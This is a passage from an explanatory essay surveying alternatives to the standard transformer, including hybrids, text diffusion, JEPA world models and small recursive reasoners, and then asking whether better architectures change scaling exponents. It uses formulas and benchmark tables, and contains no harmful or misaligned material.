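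Z.ai has built both a recurrent hybrid and a looped model. GLM-5.3-Flash, released in August, has 34 Kimi Delta Attention layers and 11 sparse attention layers. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* calls it a "super hybrid" because both kinds of layer are efficient. The company's flagship model, released three months later, keeps attention in every layer and adds a loop. Z.ai evidently hasn't settled on one replacement for the standard transformer, and neither has the rest of the industry.

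### New routes or new parts

All these models still learn by predicting the next token, from much the same kind of text as a transformer. The new parts also fit easily into the old design. A Gated DeltaNet head takes the same queries, keys and values as an attention head, so the Allen Institute's team could swap one for the other and keep the rest of the layer. A looped model may contain no new kind of layer, and Raschka calls looping a "tiny architectural tweak". He also asks whether developers are "simply polishing the same architectural foundations", and hybrids and looped models provide little evidence that they are doing more than that.

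There is a better case for treating hybrids as a separate route. If the conjecture about transformers is right, hybrids can solve some problems in one pass that no transformer can, whatever its size. Their recurrent layers also do something close to learning as they read. In the numerical example, the decayed memory returned 4.5 for a key whose value should have been 8, and the erase and write steps together added the missing 3.5. Correcting a memory by the size of its error is a simple learning rule, and it operates after training ends. Someone who thinks AGI needs continual learning might see this as an early form of it.

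Olmo Hybrid's recurrent memory is still limited. Each recurrent layer stores about half a million numbers, its older contents fade, and it starts empty with each new text. A developer could save the memory and load it again later, but the weights that determine what it stores would stay the same. The tests of Olmo Hybrid do not show that it improves from one task to the next.

Looping does less than recurrence to overcome the limit of fixed depth. A transformer that makes two or three passes through a block can follow a longer shell game than an unlooped one with the same weights, but the fixed number of passes still limits the length. Removing that limit would require the number of passes to grow with the problem. Mixture-of-recursions, a research design, moves in that direction by using a small network to set how many passes each token gets.

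A hybrid might reach AGI where a transformer failed if the obstacle were the computing resources needed for very long texts, or the need to keep track of many changes without writing them down. But hybrids and looped models use the same data and training methods as transformers, so they would face any obstacle that comes from those. All three are best seen as variants of one route, though hybrids differ more from transformers than looped models do. It is still unknown whether a very large language model could work without any attention, since the only model in the gallery that does has seven billion parameters.

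## Larger departures: text diffusion, world models and brain-inspired designs

Hybrids and looped models keep next-token prediction as their objective. Text diffusion models and LeCun's world models replace that objective, though most still run on ordinary transformer layers. Small recursive reasoners and brain-inspired designs change how the network itself computes.

### Text diffusion

A diffusion model learns to repair damaged data, then creates new data by repairing pure noise. Image generators have worked this way for years. For text, the damage is usually masking, which replaces tokens with blanks. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, used masking to train LLaDA, the best-known open text diffusion model.

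1. In training, a program picks a masking rate $t$ between 0 and 1 at random and blanks out each token with that probability.
2. The network predicts all the blanked tokens at once, using the visible tokens on both sides.
3. To write an answer, the network starts with nothing but blanks and predicts every token.
4. The program keeps the most confident predictions, blanks out the rest again, and repeats until no blanks remain.

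Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{masked}} \log p(x_i \mid x_t)\right]$$

where $x_t$ is the damaged text and $p(x_i \mid x_t)$ is the probability the network gives to the correct token. Dividing by $t$ makes up for the smaller number of blanks at low masking rates.

LLaDA uses a standard transformer, except that each position can use later tokens as well as earlier ones. In their 2026 survey, *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues stress that diffusion is a way to train a network and sample from it, "not its architecture". Researchers have also used diffusion with a recurrent-style network to model DNA, so a developer could combine it with a hybrid.

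The main attraction is speed. An ordinary model needs one pass through the network for every token it writes, while a diffusion model can fill in many tokens per pass. But it chooses the tokens within a pass independently, so they may not fit together. If "she sells" and "they sell" are equally likely, a model that picks both words at once, giving each option its correct probability of a half, will produce a mismatch such as "she sell" half the time. Developers reduce such errors by accepting only confident predictions and by letting later passes revise earlier choices. Most large diffusion models also write in blocks from left to right, using diffusion within each block. This lets them write answers of any length and reuse the stored keys and values of finished blocks.

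LLaDA has eight billion parameters and was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens. It scored 65.9 on MMLU, against 65.4 for Meta's Llama 3 8B, which was trained on 15 trillion. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it scored 49.8 against Llama's 57.6. Because the two models were trained on different data, it is more useful to compare LLaDA's design with ordinary models that Nie and colleagues trained on LLaDA's data. Across six tasks, with up to about $10^{23}$ operations of training, the two kinds of model did about equally well. Nie and colleagues conclude that abilities such as following instructions come from modelling the distribution of text well, in whatever order. LLaDA is good evidence for this because it acquired those abilities without being trained to predict the next token.

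Later models are larger, and some began as ordinary language models. In *LLaDA2.0*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) converted Ling-flash-2.0, a 100-billion-parameter model. They point out that an ordinary model is a diffusion model with a block size of one. From there, they gradually enlarged the block until it covered a whole text of 4,096 tokens, then shrank it to a practical size. In *LLaDA MoE v2*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a mixture-of-experts diffusion model from scratch. In *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), a Google DeepMind team converted Gemma 4 using less than a tenth as many tokens as were used to train Gemma 4 itself.

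| Diffusion model | Total parameters | Origin | Ordinary model for comparison | Test | Diffusion | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA2.0-flash | 100 billion | Converted | Ling-flash-2.0 (its source) | Average of a broad benchmark set | 73.2 | 72.2 |
| LLaDA MoE v2 | 30 billion | From scratch, 23.5 trillion tokens | Qwen3 30B, 36 trillion tokens | Average of 15 benchmarks | 58.6 | 64.4 |
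| DiffusionGemma | 25 billion | Converted | Gemma 4 26B (its source) | AIME 2026, a mathematics contest | 69.1 | 88.3 |

LLaDA2.0's one-point lead could come from the further training involved in the conversion rather than from diffusion. A 16-billion-parameter version scored slightly lower than the model it was converted from. LLaDA MoE v2 beat Qwen3 on only one of the 15 benchmarks, but it was trained on about two-thirds as much data.

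DiffusionGemma allows an unusually clean test of how diffusion affects scores, because the same weights can also write from left to right. In that mode it scored 84.2 on AIME, so diffusion accounted for about 15 of the 19 points by which it had trailed Gemma 4, and changes to the model for only about four. Those changes accounted for most of the gap on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, where Gemma 4 scored 77.1 and DiffusionGemma scored 71.4 writing from left to right and 69.1 using diffusion.

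In exchange, DiffusionGemma is very fast. It starts each block with 256 random tokens instead of blanks and usually needs about 12 passes to turn them into text. When a chip serves one user, it spends most of its time fetching weights from memory, so a pass over 256 tokens takes only 3.2 times as long as a pass over one. In the team's test, this gave

$$\frac{19.74\ \text{tokens per pass}}{0.01356\ \text{seconds per pass}} \approx 1{,}456\ \text{tokens per second}$$

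compared with 204 for Gemma 4, or 303 when Gemma used a common trick for drafting several tokens ahead. The advantage is largest for a single user. With around 32 requests at once, the ordinary model keeps the chip busy anyway and starts to produce more text in total.

#### What diffusion costs to train

Developers often convert existing models to diffusion because training diffusion models from scratch has a reputation for taking a lot of computation. An earlier study found that a diffusion model needed about 16 times as much computation as an ordinary model to reach the same loss. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 small models for the largest controlled comparison so far, *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*. They found that the size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers build and score the models.

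| Diffusion design | Computation needed, relative to an ordinary model |
|---|---|
| Whole text at once, older scoring method | 17.8 times |
| Same models, scored in the order they actually write | 12.8 times |
| Blocks of 32 tokens | 9.6 times |
| Blocks of 32, with separate parts for reading and writing | 7.8 times |
| Blocks of 8, with separate parts | 4.6 times |
| Blocks of 4, with separate parts | 3.0 times |

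The older method averages over random orders of filling in the blanks, but in use the model fills in its most confident predictions first. Correcting for this removed almost a third of the apparent gap. Most of the remaining improvement came from smaller blocks, which make the model more like an ordinary one. Smaller blocks also limit speed, because a model with blocks of four can't write more than four tokens per pass. DiffusionGemma's kind of diffusion, which starts from random tokens, may take even more compute to train. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate of 23 times as much.

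These figures may still be too pessimistic about diffusion. Zhu and colleagues found that, with $10^{20}$ operations of training, a diffusion model does best when each update uses about 3.4 million tokens, while an earlier formula gives about one million for an ordinary model. The diffusion model probably needs more because it learns only from the blanked tokens, about half of each batch. Wang and colleagues used half a million tokens per update for every model, which probably handicapped the diffusion models more than the ordinary ones.

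The result is also hard to reconcile with LLaDA's. Nie and colleagues argue that loss is a poor guide to performance on real tasks, but in Wang and colleagues' tests, models with lower loss generally did better on benchmarks. The gap could narrow as models grow, since Nie and colleagues' comparison used up to a thousand times as much computation. Their comparison was also less strict, because their larger diffusion models and baselines differed slightly in size. Settling the question would take a carefully matched comparison at about $10^{22}$ operations.

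Diffusion may have an advantage when data is scarce. Wang and colleagues cite two studies in which diffusion eventually outperformed ordinary training when models trained repeatedly on the same limited text. Each pass blanks out different tokens, so the same text gives the model new prediction tasks. This may matter more than speed to someone who thinks AGI needs to learn from less data.

#### Commercial models

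Google previewed its Gemini Diffusion model in May 2025. Willison (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, recalls measuring it at 857 tokens per second and says Google announced nothing more about it until the open-weight DiffusionGemma appeared a year later.

Inception, a start-up that specialises in text diffusion, has gone further commercially. In Google's own tests, Inception's Mercury 2 scored 91.7 on AIME, above both DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4, at about 600 tokens per second. Inception itself claims, in *Diffusion at Scale*, that Mercury 3, launched in October 2026, is more than 40 times as large as the first Mercury, generates 1,068 tokens per second and outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, fast, cheap models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The company hasn't published Mercury 3's size, but in *Introducing Mercury 2.5* it had already called the previous version the largest diffusion language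 model ever trained, to its knowledge.

Nobody is known to have trained a diffusion model with the size, computation and data of the leading ordinary models. Kuleshov, who co-founded Inception, and his colleagues acknowledge this in their survey, and they leave open whether diffusion can make models more intelligent or only faster. Their best argument that it could make them more intelligent is indirect. Reinforcement learning and written reasoning both require a model to generate huge amounts of text, so a faster model could do more of both in the same time. But the extra attempts are worth less if each one is worse, a risk that DiffusionGemma's AIME score illustrates.

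### World models that predict representations

LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, learns to predict an abstract summary of what it can't see. The version for video, V-JEPA, works in four steps:

1. A program divides a clip into small patches and hides some of them.
2. A network called the student encoder turns the visible patches into a representation, which is a set of lists of numbers.
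3. A second network, the predictor, uses this to guess the representation of the hidden patches.
4. A third network, the target encoder, sees the whole clip and supplies the answers, and training reduces the difference.

In symbols, with $x$ for the visible part of the clip, $m$ for the positions of the hidden patches and $y$ for the whole clip, training minimises

$$\left\lVert P_\phi\!\left(E_\theta(x), m\right) - E_{\bar\theta}(y) \right\rVert_1$$

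at the hidden positions. $E_\theta$ is the student encoder, $P_\phi$ is the predictor and $E_{\bar\theta}$ is the target encoder.

If both encoders gave the same representation for every clip, the prediction error would be zero, but the system would have learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. A model that predicts pixels avoids this problem because its targets come from the video itself, not from an encoder.

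JEPA's protection, as *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) explains, is to treat the networks differently. Training adjusts the student encoder and the predictor to reduce the error, but leaves the target encoder out of this. Instead, the target encoder's weights follow a running average of the student's:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \mu\bar\theta + (1-\mu)\theta$$

If $\mu$ is 0.999, the target moves a thousandth of the way towards the student at each step. Training therefore has to reduce the error by improving the guesses, since it can't directly make the answers easier. This makes collapse unlikely but still possible, because the collapsed solution still exists. Another method, which LeCun helped develop, adds a penalty whenever a number in the representation varies too little from one input to another. A collapsed encoder's output doesn't vary at all, so it would receive the full penalty.

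Meta's V-JEPA 2, described in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), is the main large test of the idea. Its encoder is a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters, so JEPA changes the objective and the arrangement of the networks but keeps a familiar design within them. Meta trained the model on more than a million hours of internet video. *World Models* (2026), a survey, gives its accuracy as 77.3 per cent on Something-Something v2, a test of recognising what people are doing with objects.

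To control a robot, the team froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video. This predictor takes a possible action and predicts the representation of the scene afterwards. The user provides a picture of the goal, and the system predicts the results of many sequences of actions. It chooses the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal, carries out the first action, then looks again and replans. The system could move objects with robot arms that hadn't appeared in its training data, without training or reward for the particular task.

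V-JEPA 2 makes impressive use of 62 hours of robot data, but it also trained on a million hours of video, about 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. A child still understands the physical world far better. LeCun's diagnosis is that language models fall short mainly because they learn from text. If that were a complete explanation, this much video should have brought a system closer to a child. The gap suggests that how a system learns matters as well as what it learns from, though the comparison is rough, since V-JEPA 2 is small and a child can touch things as well as watch.

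LeCun left Meta around the end of 2025 to found AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) Labs, which aims to build systems that understand the physical world, remember and plan. The best-documented results for this approach come from V-JEPA 2 and work that builds on it. *RoboJEPA* (2026) keeps V-JEPA's encoder frozen and scales up the predictor that handles actions. The review *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes several other follow-ups. In one, researchers examined the method's components and found that planning works well when the system both takes actions into account and predicts representations rather than pixels. Another allows for several possible futures, but so far only in theory and toy experiments. A third repairs representations that collapse when the system is in use, so collapse is not fully solved.

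Nobody has yet tested whether JEPA improves with scale as reliably as language models do, or whether it can handle plans much longer than those for moving a cup. Nor has anyone shown that the method leads to abstract reasoning, which AGI would need as much as physical skill.

### Small recursive reasoners

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, published in June 2025, has only 27 million parameters. Its two small networks run at different speeds, with the fast one taking several steps for each step of the slow one. An outer loop feeds the result back in to be refined. After training on about 1,000 tasks, the model solved about 40 per cent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, Chollet's original set. Many commercial language models of the time scored lower.

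Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung simplified the design. Her Tiny Recursive Model, introduced by Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, has one network with two layers and seven million parameters. It keeps three things in memory: the puzzle $x$, its current answer $y$ and a set of working notes $z$. First it updates the notes several times, then it updates the answer:

$$z \leftarrow f(x, y, z) \quad \text{(several times)}, \qquad y \leftarrow f(y, z)$$

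The model repeats the whole procedure up to 16 times. It scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The function $f$ is usually a small stack of transformer layers, but *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) builds the same kind of reasoner from a recurrent hybrid. The design changes how often and in what order the layers run, much as looped language models do.

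The Hierarchical Reasoning Model attracted so much attention that ARC Prize tested it on hidden puzzles, then removed parts to see which ones mattered. The model scored 32 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, according to a summary called *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reported that, unexpectedly, the hierarchy contributed little to the gains, since a transformer of similar size did almost as well in its place. The outer loop mattered much more, especially during training.

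The team also found that training on one puzzle did little to help the model solve another. Most of its performance came from training on the solved examples that accompany the test puzzles. In effect, it had learned a separate rule for each puzzle and only a little general skill at solving them.

The Tiny Recursive Model has similar limits. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025), the model's accuracy fell to zero without the label that identifies each puzzle, so it can't attempt a new puzzle until it has trained on that puzzle's examples. About 11 points of its score came from voting across its answers to many altered copies of each puzzle. It reached most of its accuracy on the first round of recursion. This fits ARC Prize's finding about the earlier model if the loop mainly helps train a small network and only secondarily lets it work on a puzzle for longer.

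Even the benefit of recursion is uncertain, since Vakde's small transformer did almost exactly as well on both benchmarks. Nobody has shown that the recursive models' success carries over to work where the problems aren't known in advance.

### Two designs inspired by the brain

Pathway, an AI start-up, introduced an architecture for language models in *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025). It represents a text as activity in a large population of artificial neurons, of which only a small share are active at once. When activity in neuron $j$ leads to activity in neuron $i$, the connection between them gets stronger:

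$$\sigma_{ij} \leftarrow \sigma_{ij} + y_i x_j$$

Here $x_j$ and $y_i$ are the activities of the two neurons. If they are 2 and 3, the connection grows by 6. If either neuron is silent, the connection doesn't change. Neuroscientists call this Hebbian learning. The strengthened connections are the model's memory of what it has read, and affect how it processes later words.

A modern recurrent layer also adds the product of two sets of activities to a matrix, which is how it stores a value under a key. The Dragon Hatchling is therefore fairly closely related to the recurrent layers in hybrids, though it places different restrictions on its neurons. It also learns by predicting the next token, so it departs from standard language models only in its architecture.

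In Pathway's experiments, the design matched GPT-2-style transformers on language and translation tasks when both had the same data and number of parameters, from 10 million to one billion. This is a respectable start, but GPT-2 is an old design, and a good hybrid would probably be harder to match. The paper's subtitle calls the design "the missing link" between transformers and models of the brain. The language tests can't confirm that interpretation, and resembling a brain doesn't necessarily make a design more capable.

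Sakana AI's *Continuous Thought Machines* (2025) takes a different idea from neuroscience, the timing of neural activity. Its model thinks about one input over a series of internal steps, or ticks. *Continuous Memory Machines* (2026) sets out the calculation:

$$a^t = f(z^t, o^t), \qquad z_i^{t+1} = g_i(A_i^t), \qquad y^{t+1} = W\,\text{vec}(S^{t+1})$$

1. A shared network $f$ combines the neurons' current activity $z^t$ with what the model observes, $o^t$, to give each neuron a new signal.
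2. Each neuron $i$ has its own small network $g_i$, which looks at that neuron's recent signals $A_i^t$ and decides how active it will be next.
3. The model measures how closely each pair of neurons has been active together and records this in the matrix $S$, giving more weight to recent ticks.
4. It reads its answer $y$ from that matrix, and also uses the matrix to decide which part of the input to look at next.

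For example, if two neurons both have activity (1, 0, 1) over three ticks, the products of their activities add up to 2, ignoring the extra weight on recent ticks. If the second neuron's activity is instead (0, 1, 0), the total is zero. An ordinary network uses only the current activities, so 1,000 neurons give it 1,000 numbers. The same neurons form about 500,000 pairs, each with its own total, which gives this design a much richer description of its activity.

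Sakana AI tested the design on image recognition, mazes and other small problems, to explore the idea rather than set records. The model can spend more ticks on harder inputs, which is attractive for reasoning. But each tick depends on the one before, so chips can't compute them in parallel, which was also one of the LSTM's main weaknesses. We can't tell from these results how the design would perform as a large language model, or whether its synchronised neurons would still give it an advantage over an ordinary network with the same computing budget at that scale.

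### How far each family has come

| Family | What it changes | First proposal | Largest model described | Strongest controlled comparison | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text diffusion | Objective and order of writing; usually a transformer inside | 2021 | 100 billion parameters when converted, 30 billion from scratch; Mercury 3's size is undisclosed | About 1,700 small models, in which diffusion needed 3 to 13 times the computation | Controlled comparison; already in commercial use, with no known frontier run |
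| JEPA | Objective and arrangement of networks; transformers inside | 2022 | 1.2 billion parameters (V-JEPA 2) | Small tests of which parts help a robot to plan | Small-scale test |
| Recursive reasoners | Architecture, mainly the order in which layers run | 2025 | 27 million parameters | ARC Prize's swap of the hierarchy for a similar-sized transformer, which made little difference | Controlled comparison, on puzzles only |
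| Dragon Hatchling | Architecture | 2025 | 1 billion parameters | Pathway's own tests against GPT-2-style transformers with the same data | Small-scale test |
| Continuous Thought Machine | Architecture | 2025 | Small models for images and puzzles | Sakana AI's own tests against LSTMs and other small networks | Small-scale test |

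## Whether a better architecture changes what extra computation buys

Researchers have tested most of the larger departures from the transformer only at small sizes. How much those tests reveal about larger models depends on whether the gap between two designs stays the same as training runs grow. If a better architecture always cuts the computation needed by the same factor, a developer with a big enough budget can get the same results from the worse one by using more computation. If that factor grows with the budget, a developer who keeps the worse architecture falls further behind with every larger run and may eventually be unable to afford enough computation to catch up.

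### A constant gap or a growing one

Suppose two designs have the same irreducible loss, and developers divide each computing budget $C$ between model size and data as well as possible. The old design's loss above that floor is $aC^{-p}$, and the new design's is $bC^{-q}$. Here $p$ and $q$ are the scaling exponents for computation. To find the compute-equivalent gain, give the old design $C$ operations and look for the budget $C'$ at which the new design does equally well:

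$$bC'^{-q} = aC^{-p} \quad\Rightarrow\quad g(C) = \frac{C}{C'} = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/q} C^{\,1-p/q}$$

When $p = q$, the power of $C$ is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. With both exponents at 0.10, for example, a design whose coefficient is 10 per cent lower has a gain of $(1/0.9)^{10}$, or about 2.9. If a design instead has an exponent of 0.11 and no advantage at $10^{18}$ operations, its gain rises by 23 per cent with every tenfold increase in computation.

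| Old design's budget (operations) | Gain with a 10% lower coefficient | Gain with an exponent of 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{18}$ | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| $10^{20}$ | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| $10^{22}$ | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| $10^{24}$ | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| $10^{26}$ | 2.9 | 5.3 |

The steeper design overtakes the other at about $10^{23}$ operations. It needs far more computation to overcome the other's initial advantage when their exponents differ slightly than when they differ a lot.

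The shared floor is an assumption. A weak design might level off above the loss of an ideal predictor, and no amount of computation would then let it match a better design.

### What early comparisons found

The first large study suggested that architectures differ only by a constant factor. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues trained LSTMs and another recurrent design on growing shares of a billion-word dataset. The exponent relating loss to dataset size was almost exactly the same for both, 0.066, so doubling the data lowered the loss by about 4.4 per cent with either design. Two speech-recognition systems also shared an exponent. Hestness and colleagues concluded that researchers should be able to compare architectures on small datasets and expect the same relative gains on large ones.

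However, all of those language and speech models were built largely from recurrent layers, so the study couldn't show the effect of a larger change in design. It also measured the effect of more data rather than more computation, and its language fits had no term for irreducible loss. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) shows that leaving out this term can make an exponent look less than half its true size.

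Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, compared ten designs at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters and found very different slopes. Here are four of them:

| Design | Loss of smallest model | Loss of largest model | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.47 (16 million parameters) | 1.49 (2.9 billion) | 0.54 |
| Evolved Transformer, found by automated search | 2.45 (19 million) | 1.55 (2.2 billion) | 0.44 |
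| Lightweight convolutions | 2.50 (17 million) | 1.75 (2.3 billion) | 0.32 |
| Performer, with a cheaper form of attention | 2.88 (16 million) | 2.16 (0.7 billion) | 0.25 |

The first three were nearly tied at the smallest size. Anyone who tested only at that size might have chosen convolutions, which fell far behind at larger sizes. Tay and colleagues advised caution about using an expensive training run on a design that drastically changes attention.

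But they trained every model for the same number of steps with the same optimizer and learning-rate schedule. A design that needed different settings could have appeared to scale badly. So the slopes show more convincingly that small tests can mislead than that any particular design has a low exponent.

Later recurrent designs have done much better, so the LSTM's problem probably wasn't recurrence itself. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) found in *xLSTM Scaling Laws* that xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM, consistently reached a lower loss than transformers for the same computation, in tests with up to seven billion parameters. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Shen and colleagues in which models without standard attention scaled much as transformers do, also up to seven billion parameters. The Allen Institute's hybrid had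 a better constant than its transformer, but the fits couldn't establish that its exponent was different.

### The LSTM's disadvantage

Gundlach and colleagues measured how much computation transformers save over LSTMs at different scales. They trained LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million on the same web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

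A single figure for the gain would therefore have depended on the chosen target. *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) describes the same problem in image recognition, where the estimated pace of progress can vary about tenfold between an easy target and a hard one.

With an irreducible loss of 1.9, Gundlach and colleagues' fits give the LSTM a coefficient of 39.7 and an exponent of 0.067. The transformer's coefficient is 86.2 and its exponent is 0.093. Putting these into the formula gives

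$$g(C) = \left(\frac{39.7}{86.2}\right)^{1/0.093} C^{\,1-0.067/0.093} \approx 0.00024\,C^{0.28}$$

A transformer can thus match an LSTM trained with $10^{18}$ operations using about 26 times fewer. If the transformer is instead the one trained with $10^{18}$ operations, an LSTM needs about 91 times as many to match it. The second ratio is larger because the LSTM has to move much further along its flatter curve to catch up. Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolated gain of 77 at 2017 budgets seems to be calculated this second way.

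If the same lines held at $10^{25}$ operations, an LSTM would need nearly 50,000 times as much computation as a transformer. That would be about $5 \times 10^{29}$ operations, hundreds of times more than any publicly known training run has used. In that case, extra computation could not in practice have made up for using an LSTM instead of a transformer.

#### How much everything else contributed

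The other changes Gundlach and colleagues tested contributed less than a factor of 10 in total. Undoing four refinements made to the transformer since 2017 lowered the exponent only from 0.093 to 0.089. Individual tests suggested that the four contributed a combined factor of 3.55, but removing them all at once lost only a factor of 1.33. Testing parts one at a time can therefore overstate their value, because removing one part can also make the others work less well. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T.

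Gundlach and colleagues then reconstructed the total gain since 2012 at a typical large budget for 2023, $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations:

$$352 \times 3.7 \times 2.6 \approx 3{,}400$$

The factor of 352 comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. The 3.7 comes from dividing computation better between model size and data, and the 2.6 covers the remaining changes. Because these factors multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the two larger ones make up 88 per cent of the total.

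That share is uncertain because the largest transformers in the experiment used around $10^{17}$ operations, and the 2023 figure is extrapolated to tens of thousands of times more computation. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25 per cent smaller or larger while keeping the measured loss at $10^{16}$ operations, the total ranged from 485 to almost 36,000. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain in these tests, so that conclusion is more reliable than the total.

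The measured gap between the two designs might also be too small or too large. All the texts were only 128 tokens long, which gave the transformers little chance to use their advantage on longer passages. But researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap.

Mixture of experts may be a second architectural change whose value grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues treat its gain as a constant factor of two. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found larger gains that grow with scale. One estimated a factor of seven at $10^{22}$ operations and the other a factor of 20 at only $10^{20}$, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

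A gain that grows with scale also makes the pace of progress hard to state, because the pace depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Even if nobody invents anything new, the efficiency of the series appears to improve by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers. The second result rests on their assumption that mixture-of-experts models are more efficient than ordinary transformers by a constant factor of two.

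Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested combinations of model recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025 in training runs of up to $10^{19}$ operations. At that size, better data was worth a factor of 12 and better model recipes a factor of 3.7. All the recipes were for transformers, so the result fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that refinements to the transformer save little at small scale. Patel and Han suspect that these refinements mainly helped by keeping much larger training runs from breaking down, which a small test can't measure.

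### A recipe that got worse with scale

The factor of 3.7 comes from changing how developers split extra computation between model size and data, with the architecture unchanged. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to use most of any extra computation for larger models and relatively little for more data. In Gundlach and colleagues' version of this advice, model size grows as $C^{0.73}$ and data as $C^{0.27}$, where $C$ is computation. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate.

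For a run of $10^{23}$ operations, the 2020 rule gives a model with about 220 billion parameters and 75 billion training tokens. The Chinchilla law, with its re-estimated constants, gives about 29 billion parameters and 570 billion tokens. The resulting difference in loss is equivalent to using about 4 times as much computation. The equivalent factor is only 1.5 at $10^{21}$ operations and 17 at $10^{25}$.

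The gain grows because the 2020 rule gives large models too little data. When data grows only as $C^{0.27}$, the loss due to limited data falls as $C^{-0.10}$. With the best division of the budget, the total loss above the floor falls as $C^{-0.18}$. A poor recipe can therefore make a good architecture's exponent look worse than it is.

These gains are hypothetical, because nobody knows how closely developers followed the 2020 advice. GPT-3, for example, was smaller and trained on more data than that advice recommended, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens.

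Kaplan and colleagues went wrong partly because they extrapolated from small models and left out embedding parameters, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced the disagreement between the 2020 and 2022 results in two-layer transformers by changing whether they counted that table. Counting it hardly matters in a large model, but in the smallest models Gundlach and colleagues trained, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 32 numbers for each, the table takes up nearly all of the 1.6 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues avoid this mistake because they count the table and fit loss directly against computation. But their smallest models are still very unlike the ones whose performance they extrapolate to.

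### Are the exponents fixed?

Two papers from 2026 seem to give opposite answers. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that general mechanisms fix the exponents of today's language models, and that changes in data and architecture affect only the coefficients. They write the loss as

$$L = L_0 + \frac{c_D}{D^{1/3}} + \frac{c_m}{m} + \frac{c_\ell}{\ell}$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens, $m$ is the model's width (how many numbers it uses for each position) and $\ell$ is its number of layers. They explain the three terms as follows:

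- The data term comes from softmax. As a model becomes more confident in its predictions, softmax makes the training signal shrink in a way that gives an exponent of one-third.
- The width term comes from crowding. A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so they interfere with each other, and doubling the width halves the interference.
- The depth term comes from averaging. Many layers do similar work and partly cancel each other's errors, so doubling the number of layers halves this part of the loss.

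A transformer of width $m$ and depth $\ell$ has roughly $12m^2\ell$ parameters. If width and depth grow together, each grows as the cube root of model size, so the loss from limited size falls with an exponent of one-third, as does the loss from limited data. When model size and data each grow as the square root of computation, the exponent for computation is one-sixth, so a developer needs 64 times the computation to halve the loss above the floor. In this theory, lowering a coefficient by 10 per cent everywhere would still reduce the computation needed by a factor of $(1/0.9)^6$, or about 1.9.

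The theory fits the Chinchilla data well. The re-estimated exponents, 0.35 for model size and 0.37 for data, are both close to one-third. Liu and Gore also get good fits from two other families of transformers, though one family covers too narrow a range to test the width and depth terms well. They expect looped models and mixtures of experts to keep the same exponents as long as the three mechanisms still operate.

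Other results make the exponents look less universal. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers on real text and on progressively simpler imitations of it. The exponent for model size changed steadily as the text became simpler, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5 rather than one-third. Exponents for computation also vary between studies of ordinary transformers, from about 0.09 in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments to 0.15 in Hoffmann and colleagues' original fit. Liu and Gore could reply that small or briefly trained models haven't yet reached the range where their theory applies. That is plausible, but it limits how much small experiments can support or undermine the theory.

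#### Models that grow during training

Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, report that they changed the exponent in two ways. Both concern depth. Each layer of a modern transformer adds its output to a running total. The total tends to grow from layer to layer, so later layers make less and less difference to it. A boundary operator between blocks of layers counteracts this by shrinking the total to a standard size and adding back the output of the opening block:

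$$h \leftarrow \text{Norm}(h) + \alpha e$$

Here $h$ is the running total, $e$ is the opening block's output, and $\alpha$ sets how much of it to add.

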